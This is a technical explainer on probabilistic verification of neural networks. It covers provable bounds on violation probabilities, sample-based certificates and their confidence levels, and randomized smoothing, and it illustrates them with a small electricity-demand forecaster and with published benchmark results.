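Using random samples doesn't determine which column a method belongs in either. *BaB-prob* (2025) also uses branch and bound to verify probabilities, but in its experiments it estimates the probability of each part from 100,000 random samples. An unlucky sample could make its verdict false, so the verdict needs a confidence level, which was above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the problems it verified. By contrast, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find roughly where safe inputs border on unsafe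 ones, then computes a guaranteed range for the probability of safety. Unlucky samples can make this range wider but not false.

People usually give up the guarantee in the top left cell because it takes too much computation. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) deals with networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks are too large and complex for existing deterministic methods, so the paper combines network verification with conformal inference, which derives its guarantee from calibration data.

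### Three sentences to classify

Each of these sentences belongs in one cell of the table.

1. "For every pair of readings in the square, the forecast gives demand at most a 5% chance of exceeding capacity." A branch-and-bound verifier returned "proved".
2. "With 99.9% confidence, no perturbation of ℓ₂ size below 0.5 changes the class that the smoothed classifier gives this photograph." A program classified 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph.
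3. "A network drawn at random from this Bayesian model is safe on the whole input set with probability at least 90%." A program drew some weights at random, built a box of similar weights around each draw, and used bound propagation to prove that every network in the boxes it kept is safe. The boxes don't overlap, and their exact probabilities add up to 90%.

Sentence 1 is an "always" claim backed by a proof. The 5% is part of the property, which must hold for every pair of readings.

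Sentence 2 also makes an "always" claim, but it is based on samples. The 99.9% describes how reliable the procedure is, and doesn't mean that one perturbation in a thousand succeeds.

Sentence 3 is a proven statement about a probability. It comes from the method of Wicker and colleagues, which uses random draws only to decide where to put the boxes. A poor set of draws would have given a figure below 90%, but it would still have been a valid lower bound.

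## Bounds on the share of inputs that violate a property

Suppose the grid operator wants μ ≤ 1.5 on the whole square, which would keep the probability of exceeding capacity to about 0.6%. This property does not hold, since μ is 2 at (1, 0), so a deterministic verifier can only return a counterexample. The operator may then want to know what share of the square violates the bound. If all pairs of readings are equally likely, that share is the violation probability, and this network is small enough to calculate it by hand.

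Where a + b and a − b are both positive, μ equals 2a, so it exceeds the limit when a is above 0.75. The part of the square where this happens has an area of 7/16. Where only a + b is positive, μ equals a + b and exceeds the limit in the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), which has an area of 1/16. A mirror-image triangle, where only a − b is positive, adds another 1/16. The square has an area of 4, so the violation probability is (9/16)/4 = 9/64, or about 14.1%.

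Calculating the exact probability that an input violates the property is usually infeasible for a large network. Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Most methods therefore compute provable lower and upper bounds on the probability and use any further computing time to narrow the gap between them.

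### Probability bounds from a single pass

An early method reuses the linear bounds that deterministic verifiers already compute, so it needs almost no extra computation. On the whole square, the linear relaxation gave μ ≤ a + 2. The limit of 1.5 therefore holds whenever a ≤ −0.5, which happens with probability 25%. The inequality ReLU(z) ≥ z gives the lower bound μ ≥ 2a, so the limit fails whenever a > 0.75, which happens with probability 12.5%. The violation probability must therefore lie between 12.5% and 75%, which is a wide range.

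Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, applied this idea to image classifiers. A verifier supplies a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds the classifier's margin anywhere in a ball around an image. If the image receives random noise, the probability of a positive margin is at least the probability that A·x + d is positive. The distribution of the network's output is intractable, but A·x + d is only a weighted sum of pixel values. For independent noise that is symmetric and at most ε in each pixel, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

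Pr[the class stays the same] ≥ 1 − exp(−m² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

where m is the value of the linear function at the clean image, assumed positive, and ‖A‖ is the ℓ₂ norm of its weights. (This compares the correct class with one other class at a time.)

Random noise is much less dangerous than an attack of the same size because independent changes mostly cancel, while an attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction. If 784 pixels all have weight w, an attacker can lower the sum by 784εw, but the formula gives a probability of at most 0.01% that random noise lowers it by more than about 120εw.

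The gains in the experiments were smaller than this comparison suggests. On MNIST handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,024 units had an average worst-case radius of 0.0316. Requiring the class to stay the same for only 99.99% of noise draws raised the certified radius by 76%, to 0.0556. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 inputs, the increase was 10.6%. Lowering the requirement from 99.99% to 5% raised the two-layer network's radius only to 0.0582. This is probably because the linear function has to stay below the margin throughout the ball, so it becomes looser as the ball grows, regardless of the noise.

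The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a share of noise draws, computed without sampling. Their results for Gaussian noise are weaker than proofs, because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. The experiments limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius, which keeps any one pixel in range 99.7% of the time. But if all 784 pixels of a digit receive independent noise at that limit, they all stay in range in only about 12% of draws.

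### Adding up boxes

Splitting the input set tightens these bounds, just as it did for deterministic proofs. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues starts with one box, the whole input space, and with the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on the probability that the property holds. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability and compute guaranteed output ranges for each.
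2. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
3. If the property fails throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Split every other box in two and return both halves to the list.

For the forecaster, a single calculation decides the half of the square where a ≤ 0. In that half, a + b and a − b both lie between −2 and 1, and the linear relaxation gives μ ≤ (2a + 4)/3 ≤ 1.33. The other half needs more splitting. The table shows the results after every undecided box has been split to a given side length.

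| Side of undecided boxes | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0–25% |
| 0.25 | 81.25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 12.5–18.75% |
| 0.125 | 84.4% | 13.3% | 2.3% | 13.3–15.6% |

The undecided boxes lie along the line where μ = 1.5. Some unsafe boxes also touch this line, but only along an edge or at a corner, which has probability zero. Part of the line is diagonal, so no finite number of boxes can follow it exactly, and the bounds approach 9/64 without reaching it. A verifier that had to decide whether the violation probability is at most 14.1% would eventually succeed, but with a threshold of exactly 9/64 it would run forever. The completeness proof by Boetius and colleagues excludes cases where the violation probability equals the threshold.

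The method needs the exact probability of each box. This is easy to compute for independent inputs, by multiplying the probabilities that each input falls within its range. It is also possible for mixtures and for Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. Correlated Gaussian inputs need an extra linear layer at the front of the network to produce them from independent ones.

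The main test used the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the verification competition, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The algorithm ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor for three networks that violate a safety property. An earlier tool computed the exact violation rates on more powerful hardware.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact violation rate | Time for exact rate |
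|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

If a user only needs to know that fewer than 5% of inputs fail, the algorithm proves this within ten seconds. Bounding the share tightly takes longer when failures are rare. After a minute on N4,9, the algorithm hadn't found any box in which every input fails, so its lower bound was zero.

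The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the network does. Boetius and colleagues tested a fairness property on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With four inputs, the running time was about the same for a layer of ten units as for a layer of 10,000, although the larger networks may not have learned a more complicated boundary. With ten units, the algorithm finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but took more than an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. The implementation ignores rounding errors, so its proofs apply to real-number arithmetic.

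### Placing the cuts near the boundary

Li and colleagues use boxes called probabilistic hulls, whose edges follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs more closely than those made by halving. Their program runs the network on random inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree separates safe samples from unsafe ones through a sequence of yes-or-no cuts, and each of its leaves is a box. The program then uses bound propagation to try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and further divides the undecided box with the highest probability.

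On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between the two bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an older tool that tracks sets of inputs through each ReLU, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took longer on every network. Halving along the longest side reached the two-hour time limit on all nine. This rule is simpler than the one Boetius and colleagues use in their experiments, so the comparison doesn't test their full method.

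The results were much worse for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. The gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points over four combinations of network and property, so in the worst case the proof only loosely bounded the probability of safe behaviour. Wide gaps arise partly because the program discards boxes below a minimum probability, here one in a thousand, and many such boxes can add up to a large undecided share. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as inputs are added.

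### Splitting on hidden units

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many to split one at a time. *BaB-prob* instead splits on the sign of a hidden unit's input, as in the proof that μ never exceeds 2. Each split makes one more ReLU exactly linear and tightens the bounds on everything computed after it.

The drawback is that the pieces are no longer boxes. Even in the forecaster they are triangles, and in 784 dimensions nobody has a quick formula for the probability that an input falls in such a piece. *BaB-prob* therefore estimates these probabilities from samples in its experiments, although the algorithm is sound and complete if the probabilities are exact.

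Each problem in the experiments was to determine whether a network would keep a positive margin over one other class, or meet a similar condition, with probability at least 95% when small Gaussian noise was added to an input. Each method had 120 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems each method settled on five benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. The *BaB-prob* figures are for the better of its two splitting rules.

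| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | *BaB-prob* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digits) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting inputs works best when there are four or five inputs, while splitting hidden units works far better when there are 30 or more. On CIFAR-100, however, PROVEN's single pass could also settle most of the problems that *BaB-prob* settled. Network size affects hidden-unit splitting more than input splitting. On fully connected digit classifiers with 1,024 units per layer, the share of problems settled fell from 100% with two hidden layers to 57% with ten.

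### Bounds on the whole output distribution

All of these methods answer a question about one threshold. An operator who hasn't chosen a limit yet would rather see the violation probability for every possible limit t. For the forecaster with uniform inputs, the same geometry as before gives

Pr[μ > t] = 3/4 − t/2 + t²/16 for t between 0 and 2,

which is 9/64 at t = 1.5 and zero at t = 2.

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes the cumulative distribution function of a network's output, or bounds on it. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces on which it is linear. If the input density is a polynomial on each piece, the program can integrate it exactly to obtain the distribution function. For smooth activation functions, the program builds one ReLU network that never falls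 below the original and another that never rises above it. It bounds other input densities from above and below in the same way. In both cases, the true distribution function lies between the two resulting curves.

The number of linear pieces can grow as fast as the layer width raised to the power of inputs times layers, so the examples are small. One is a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units that predicts the progress of diabetes, with noise in a single input. The proven upper and lower bounds on the distribution function were 0.013 apart on average. Kofnov and colleagues also estimated the distribution function from 100 million random samples, and on average 7 of 20 estimates fell outside these bounds. With that many samples the typical error is at most 0.00005, so the misses must be tiny and occur where the bounds almost touch. The samples are accurate enough for nearly any practical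 purpose, but they don't provide proven bounds.

### An attacker does not draw inputs at random

A proof that only 0.01% of inputs violate a property can still be worthless against an opponent. The argument has four steps:

1. The certificate limits the probability that an input drawn from a distribution D violates the property.
2. An attacker doesn't draw inputs from D but searches for one that violates the property.
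3. If the certificate allows any violations, such an input may exist, and a capable attacker may find it and submit it.
4. The property then fails, however small the certified probability was.

The reasoning is valid, and how much it matters depends on whether an attacker can get from an ordinary input to a failing one. For example, two networks whose inputs are uniform on a square of side 1 could each violate their property on exactly 0.01% of that square. The first network fails only on a square of side 0.01 in one corner. The second fails on 10,000 squares of side 0.0001, spaced 0.01 apart in a regular grid across the whole input square.

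Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of an ordinary input by up to 0.01. The attack works against the network with the bad corner only if the input lies within 0.01 of that corner region, which is true of 0.04% of inputs. The same attack works on every input to the speckled network, because every input is within 0.005 of a speck. A bound on the violation probability cannot distinguish the two networks, however tight it is.

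A very small region of violating inputs can be hard to find. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, strong attacks missed most of the counterexamples planted in small networks. But this difficulty offers little protection against someone who planted a counterexample and knows where it is.

To account for the attacker, the property can require the network to be right at every point within 0.01 of x, rather than only at x. The certificate then bounds the share of inputs x for which this fails. That share is 0.04% for the network with the bad corner and 100% for the speckled one. This property is harder to verify because each box must be safe together with a margin around it.

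Defenders of probabilistic bounds also reply that many hazards involve no attacker. Weng and colleagues mention rounding of input data, preprocessing and background noise. Errors from a faulty electricity meter, similarly, aren't chosen to make the forecast as wrong as possible. For such hazards a worst-case radius can be far too pessimistic, as shown by the way independent pixel noise cancels out. This reply is convincing only if D describes the noise well, including the rare large errors that matter most.

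A deterministic verdict also loses a lot of information when the property is false. A single failing input is enough for "refuted", whether the failures fill half the input space or a billionth of it. All three ACAS Xu networks in the table above would receive the same verdict, although N5,8 fails almost 15 times as often as N4,9. An engineer needs the failure rates to choose between the networks or to check whether retraining helped.

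Besides a rate, branch and bound gives a deterministic proof for every box it counts as safe, so no attacker can cause a violation inside that box. In the forecaster, all violations occur where a > 0.5. The operator could accept forecasts only when a ≤ 0.5 and use another method otherwise, which would restore an "always" guarantee for the accepted readings. A quarter of uniformly drawn readings would then need the other method, even though only 14.1% violate the property.

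*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds even when the distribution of each input, and the way the inputs depend on each other, are only partly known. Suppose the operator knows that a and b are each uniform between −1 and 1, but not how they are related. Every reading with a > 0.75 violates μ ≤ 1.5, so the violation probability is at least 12.5%. No reading with a ≤ 0.5 violates it, so the probability is at most 25%. It reaches 25% if values of a between 0.5 and 0.75 always occur with large enough values of b. The 14.1% for independent a and b is near the lower end of this range.

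Such a family allows for mistaken assumptions about D, but it accounts for an attacker only if it includes the distributions the attacker could produce. An attacker who fully controls both readings can submit (1, 0) every time, so the worst-case violation probability over a family that includes that distribution is 100%.

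## Guarantees from random samples and their confidence level

Proving a bound on the violation probability requires the network's weights and becomes slow when there are many inputs or layers. A much simpler method is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each and count the violations. The network can be a black box, and its size matters only because larger networks take longer to run. But an unlucky sample can support a false conclusion, so the certificate has to state how likely that is.

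### When no sample fails

Let p be the unknown violation probability. If the operator draws n inputs independently from the distribution D, each one has the property with probability 1 − p, and all n have it with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The operator chooses a small α, such as 1%, and finds the p at which a clean sample has exactly that probability:

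(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n

If the true violation probability is higher than this value, a clean sample had less than a 1% chance. The operator can therefore certify that the violation probability is at most 1 − α^(1/n) if the sample is clean, and certify nothing otherwise. Under this zero-failure rule, the probability of a false certificate is at most α.

For 99% confidence that at most 1 input in 1,000 violates the property, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), which rounds up to 4,603 samples, with no violations among them. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or layers, so 4,603 samples are enough for both the two-input forecaster and a network that takes photographs as input.

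Suppose the operator wants to show that μ ≤ 1.999 on the square of readings. This is false at (1, 0), where μ is 2, but only about 0.025% of uniformly drawn pairs violate it. A random sample of 4,603 pairs would contain no violation nearly a third of the time. From such a sample, the operator would correctly certify that at most 0.1% of pairs fail, but an attacker could still submit (1, 0).

### The cost of certifying rare failures

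The bound is proportional to 1/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many clean samples. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) quotes a running time of 70.9 milliseconds per input for a 152-layer image classifier optimised for speed. The last column of the table uses that figure and assumes the classifier processes one input at a time.

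| Violation probability at most | Clean samples for 99% confidence | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 4 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 10 years |

Some aviation targets are as strict as the last row. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft sets a rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures in its "Enhanced" category and allows minor failures once in a thousand flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also relates a failure's average probability per flight hour to its severity.

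A network that processes ten camera images a second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If any single bad output could cause a catastrophe, a target of one in a billion per hour would require a violation probability below about 3 in 100 trillion per image. Testing for that would take about 170 trillion samples with no violations. The FAA guidance on aircraft certification uses qualitative as well as quantitative methods, and the rule it explains includes a no-single-failure requirement for the system's design.

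More processors can shorten the running times in the table but can't produce more real data. If the grid operator has no trusted model of the readings and collects one independent pair per day, gathering 4,603 samples takes more than 12 years. Hourly readings would arrive faster, but the rule requires independent draws, and readings from neighbouring hours resemble each other.

### When some samples fail

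The operator can allow for violations by drawing a larger sample. The same 99% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 bound requires about 6,640 samples if one violation is allowed and about 8,400 if two are. The operator has to fix the sample size and the number of allowed violations before sampling, because the 99% confidence no longer holds if someone keeps extending the sample until the result looks good.

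When violations are common, an interval for the violation probability p is more useful than an upper bound. Suppose 141 of 1,000 random pairs violate the limit μ ≤ 1.5. The lower end of the exact 95% binomial confidence interval is the p at which 141 or more violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the p at which 141 or fewer would have that probability. The interval is roughly 12% to 16% and contains the true value of 9/64, or 14.1%.

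Halving the width of this interval takes about four times as many samples. Splitting the square into boxes of side 0.125 gave a range of 13.3% to 15.6% with no chance of error. A 95% interval of the same width would take about 3,500 samples. Splitting into boxes is clearly better with two inputs, but with 3,072 inputs it is infeasible, while sampling needs no more samples than it does with two.

### What the confidence level describes

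A 99% confidence level describes the procedure over repeated runs. If the operator applied the zero-failure rule to many networks, each with a fresh sample, at most 1% of the networks whose violation probability exceeds the bound would receive a certificate.

A network with a certificate can have much less than a 99% chance of being good. Suppose a supplier submits 1,000 networks, of which 10 never fail and 990 have a violation probability just above 1 in 1,000. All 10 good networks pass the test with 4,603 samples, and so do about 10 of the bad ones, since each has an almost 1% chance of passing. About half of the certificates are then false, although the procedure's guarantee still holds. The probability that a particular certificate is true also depends on how common good networks are among those tested.

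The same arithmetic applies to a developer who retrains a network after each failed test and retests it on a fresh sample. Each test has up to a 1% chance of passing a bad network, so over 100 tests the chance of passing at least one can reach 63%.

### Thousands of certificates at once

If a company issues 10,000 certificates at 99% confidence each, up to 100 of them may be false on average. To be 99% confident that all of them are true, the company can divide the permitted error equally, giving each certificate α = 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. The chance that at least one is false is then at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 1%. This is called a union bound, and it holds even if the certificates share samples.

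Correcting α so that 10,000 certificates are jointly reliable only triples the number of samples each one needs, because that number is proportional to ln(1/α). Since ln(1,000,000) is three times ln(100), each certificate needs 13,809 clean samples instead of 4,603. By contrast, reducing the violation probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion multiplies the sample size by a million.

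### Stopping early without losing confidence

PROVERO, the tool Baluta and colleagues built, uses a union bound to save samples. The user sets a threshold θ for the violation probability, a tolerance η and a permitted error δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tool returns "yes" if the true probability is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between those values either answer is acceptable, so a "yes" certifies only that the probability is at most θ + η.

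A direct approach is to estimate the probability to within η/2 and compare it with the threshold θ. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, a standard bound for this estimate requires more than 55 million samples, which take 1,083 hours at 70.9 milliseconds each. If the true probability is 30%, a less precise estimate is enough to show that it is above 10%.

PROVERO therefore starts with easier tests. It chooses two values far apart on one side of the threshold and draws enough samples to tell whether the probability is below the lower value or above the higher one. If the result answers the original question, it stops. Otherwise it tries the other side, then moves the values closer to the threshold and repeats. Each test receives an equal share of δ, so stopping early doesn't raise the total chance of error above δ. In the example, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. The reduction in samples disappears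 when the true probability is very close to the threshold.

Baluta and colleagues used the tool to find the largest radius around an image at which it still returns "yes" with θ and η both at 0.1%. They compared this radius with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed to change the class. For two six-layer convolutional digit classifiers, the correlation between radius and perturbation size was 0.96 for one and 0.69 for the other with a standard gradient attack, and 0.75 and 0.39 with a second attack. Random sampling can thus give some indication of how hard a network is to attack, but it is unreliable for some networks.

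### Moving the boundary of the safe set

SAVER, the toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, can also change the specification. It gives each output a signed distance from the boundary of the safe set, negative inside and positive outside. If too many sampled outputs are unsafe, these distances show how far the boundary would have to move. If all the sampled outputs are well inside the set, the user can shrink it and get a stronger guarantee.

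The toolbox offers two rules for the sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between the true cumulative distribution function and the one estimated from samples. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap is at most ε everywhere if

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

The other rule, from scenario optimization, places the boundary at the largest sampled distance, so every sample lies inside. The number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the share of outputs allowed to fall outside the boundary.

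In one test, a small network received inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The specification required the output to lie within 20,000 of the origin with probability 99.9%. With 99.9% confidence and ε = 0.001, the first rule required 3,800,452 samples and the scenario rule 12,510. Both confirmed the specification. The first rule then reduced the radius from 20,000 to about 767, and the scenario rule to about 16,221.

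The guarantee for the smaller radius is weaker than the paper states. The toolbox places the boundary where 99.9% of the samples are inside, but the estimated share can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8%. The difference is larger in a test with a simulated taxiing aircraft, where ε was set to 0.1 to limit the number of simulations to 381. In that test, the boundary contains 90% of the samples, but the inequality guarantees only 80%.

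The scenario rule, by contrast, requires more samples than necessary. The largest of n samples falls below the true 99.9% quantile with probability 0.999^n, as in the zero-failure rule, so 6,905 samples would be enough. The figure of 12,510 comes from a general formula for problems with any number of adjustable quantities, but this problem has only one.

### One sample for every radius

The property can also require robustness in a whole ball around each input, rather than concern only the input itself, provided that some program can check the ball. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw a random sample of images. For each image, they measure the classifier's softmax score for its chosen class and the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class. They want to show that images with a score of at least κ rarely have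 a distance below ρ.

The zero-failure rule is enough for a single pair (ρ, κ) chosen in advance. But a user may want to choose the pair after seeing the results, and a union bound is useless because there are infinitely many pairs. Each pair defines a bad region, which consists of all images with a score of at least κ and a distance below ρ. Blohm and colleagues draw enough samples to form an ε-net, meaning that the sample contains at least one point from every bad region whose probability is at least ε. If no sampled image lies in the bad region for some pair, the probability of that region must therefore be below ε.

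The required sample size depends on how flexibly the bad regions can separate points. Once each image is reduced to two numbers, every bad region is a quarter of a plane, regardless of the number of pixels. The sample size therefore doesn't depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the type of classifier.

With ε = 0.0001, the method needs 989,534 images. For one pair fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule would need about 53,000 at the same confidence level, so covering all pairs takes about 19 times as many. The final guarantee has a looser bound than ε because it concerns only images with high scores. If these make up at least 1% of all images, the method divides 0.0001 by 0.01 and guarantees, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of high-scoring images have a distance below ρ.

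A sound verifier gives a lower bound on this distance, while a gradient attack gives only an upper bound. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier for two networks that classify digits, with 31,635 images per run and ε = 0.0025. For their largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, they used an attack, so its certificates describe resistance to that attack only. A run took 39 minutes after standard training and about five hours after adversarial training.

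Blohm and colleagues checked the guarantees on separate test images. In 19 of 230 runs, the test images were inconsistent with the guarantee. At 99% confidence one would expect two or three such failures, although the check itself was subject to chance. They attribute most of the excess to their samples, which were validation images with added Gaussian noise and may not have represented the test images well.

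They also prove that such a mismatch raises the bound from ε/m to (ε + Λ)/(m − Λ), where m is the minimum share of high-scoring images and Λ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With ε = 0.0001 and m = 0.01, a mismatch of 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to about 12%. At 0.5%, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

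### Sampled ranges inside a proof

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses random samples inside a deterministic verifier. A linear relaxation needs a range for the value that enters each ReLU unit, and in deep networks the computed ranges can be far wider than the true ones. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the ball and records the lowest and highest value entering each unit. The verifier then uses these narrower ranges to choose the lines that bound each ReLU.

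The danger is that a sampled range can never be wider than the true one and is usually narrower. In the forecaster, a + b runs from −2 to 2. If the sampled values ran only from −1.9 to 1.9, the upper line for the first unit would be z/2 + 0.95. At (1, 1) the unit outputs 2, but the line gives 1.95, so it is no longer an upper bound. (Interval arithmetic is already exact in this layer, so sampling could only do harm here. It helps in later layers.)

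Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees for this. The weaker one extends the zero-failure rule to all units at once, so the final bound holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen share of the ball. The remaining inputs may include one that an attacker could use. The guarantee also needs more samples per unit in larger networks, because each unit receives a smaller part of the permitted error. For 2,000 units and 99% confidence, the paper's formula implies that 350,000 samples per unit guarantee the bound for only about 93% of the ball.

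The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input in the ball. The method widens each sampled range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. This calculation uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest and smallest values behave as the number of samples grows. It assumes that values near the extreme follow a particular family of curves, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In the paper's small example, one unit has a true range of exactly −5 to 7. With the margin included, 10,000 samples gave −5.02 to 6.99, which is still too narrow at the top.

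If each end of a range is wrong with probability p, a union bound over m units gives a confidence level of 1 − 2mp. For 2,000 units, 99% confidence requires p to be 0.0000025. The margin grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, and in one experiment with a network of about this size, the method lost its advantage over an ordinary linear relaxation once p fell below 0.005. At p = 0.005, the union bound gives no confidence. The large improvements in the paper therefore seem unlikely to come with 99% confidence for the whole network. With branch and bound, each subproblem also has its own sampled ranges and its own chance of error, which the paper's confidence figure does not include.

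On a set of 24 image-classification problems from an earlier verification competition, α,β-CROWN alone ran for 1,430 seconds, proving 15 properties, refuting three and leaving six unsettled. With PT-LiRPA, it finished in 426 seconds and also returned "safe" for those six. On two sets where α,β-CROWN alone had settled every problem, adding sampling did not change the numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts.

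In exchange, the verifier is no longer sound. A counterexample is still conclusive, but a "safe" verdict is not a proof, and its stated confidence depends on an assumption about extreme values that nobody has verified for these networks. The six additional properties may well be true, since the method found no counterexamples, but neither α,β-CROWN nor PT-LiRPA has proved them.

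## Randomized smoothing, a worst-case claim checked by sampling

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples to support a claim about every input in a ball, but it needs no assumption about extreme values because it changes the model. It replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g whose answers can change only gradually as the input moves. Cohen and colleagues define g(x) as the class that f is most likely to return after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every coordinate of x:

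g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ₂ size is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the quantile of the standard Gaussian at level p. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

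Suppose the grid operator turns the forecaster into a classifier that returns "alarm" if μ is above 1.5 and "normal" otherwise. At (0.25, 0), μ is 0.5, and the alarm region begins 0.5 away, at (0.75, 0). With σ = 0.25, noise moves the readings into the alarm region about 2.3% of the time, nearly always because it raises a by more than 2σ. So p_A is about 0.977, and R is just under 0.5.

### Why the radius covers every perturbation

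The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the cloud by δ, but if δ is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. So if f returns class A on nearly all of the old cloud, it must also return A on much of the new one.

To find the limit, the proof considers every classifier that returns A with probability p_A on the old cloud, and looks for the one that returns A least often on the new cloud. That classifier returns A at the points that are most typical of the old cloud relative to the new one, which are the points on the side away from the attack. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to δ, and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A move of length ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves class A with probability

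Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For two classes, A remains the majority answer as long as this bound is above one half, that is, when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the alarm example, after a move of σ at least 84% of the noisy copies are still classified as "normal", and a move of 2σ could reduce that share to about half. The real f can't do worse than the worst classifier, so the result holds for moves in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose.

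Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R. The alarm boundary is almost flat near (0.25, 0), so R nearly equals the true distance there. For other classifiers, g may be stable well beyond R.

### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Geometry gives p_A for two readings, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network that classifies photographs. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues therefore estimates it:

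1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Use a binomial confidence interval to turn the count into a lower bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

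The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate may have come first in the first sample partly by chance. The last step assigns all the remaining probability to a single runner-up, which can make the radius smaller than necessary but not larger.

The lower bound can never reach 1. If all n copies agree, the zero-failure rule gives p_A ≥ α^(1/n), and the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.1%, the limits are:

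| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Even a classifier that returns the same class for every input, and is therefore robust at any distance, can be certified only to 3.81σ with 100,000 noisy copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with that many copies took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti. A million copies would take about 18 minutes and raise the ceiling by only 0.54σ. Much greater confidence lowers the ceiling only slightly. With 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

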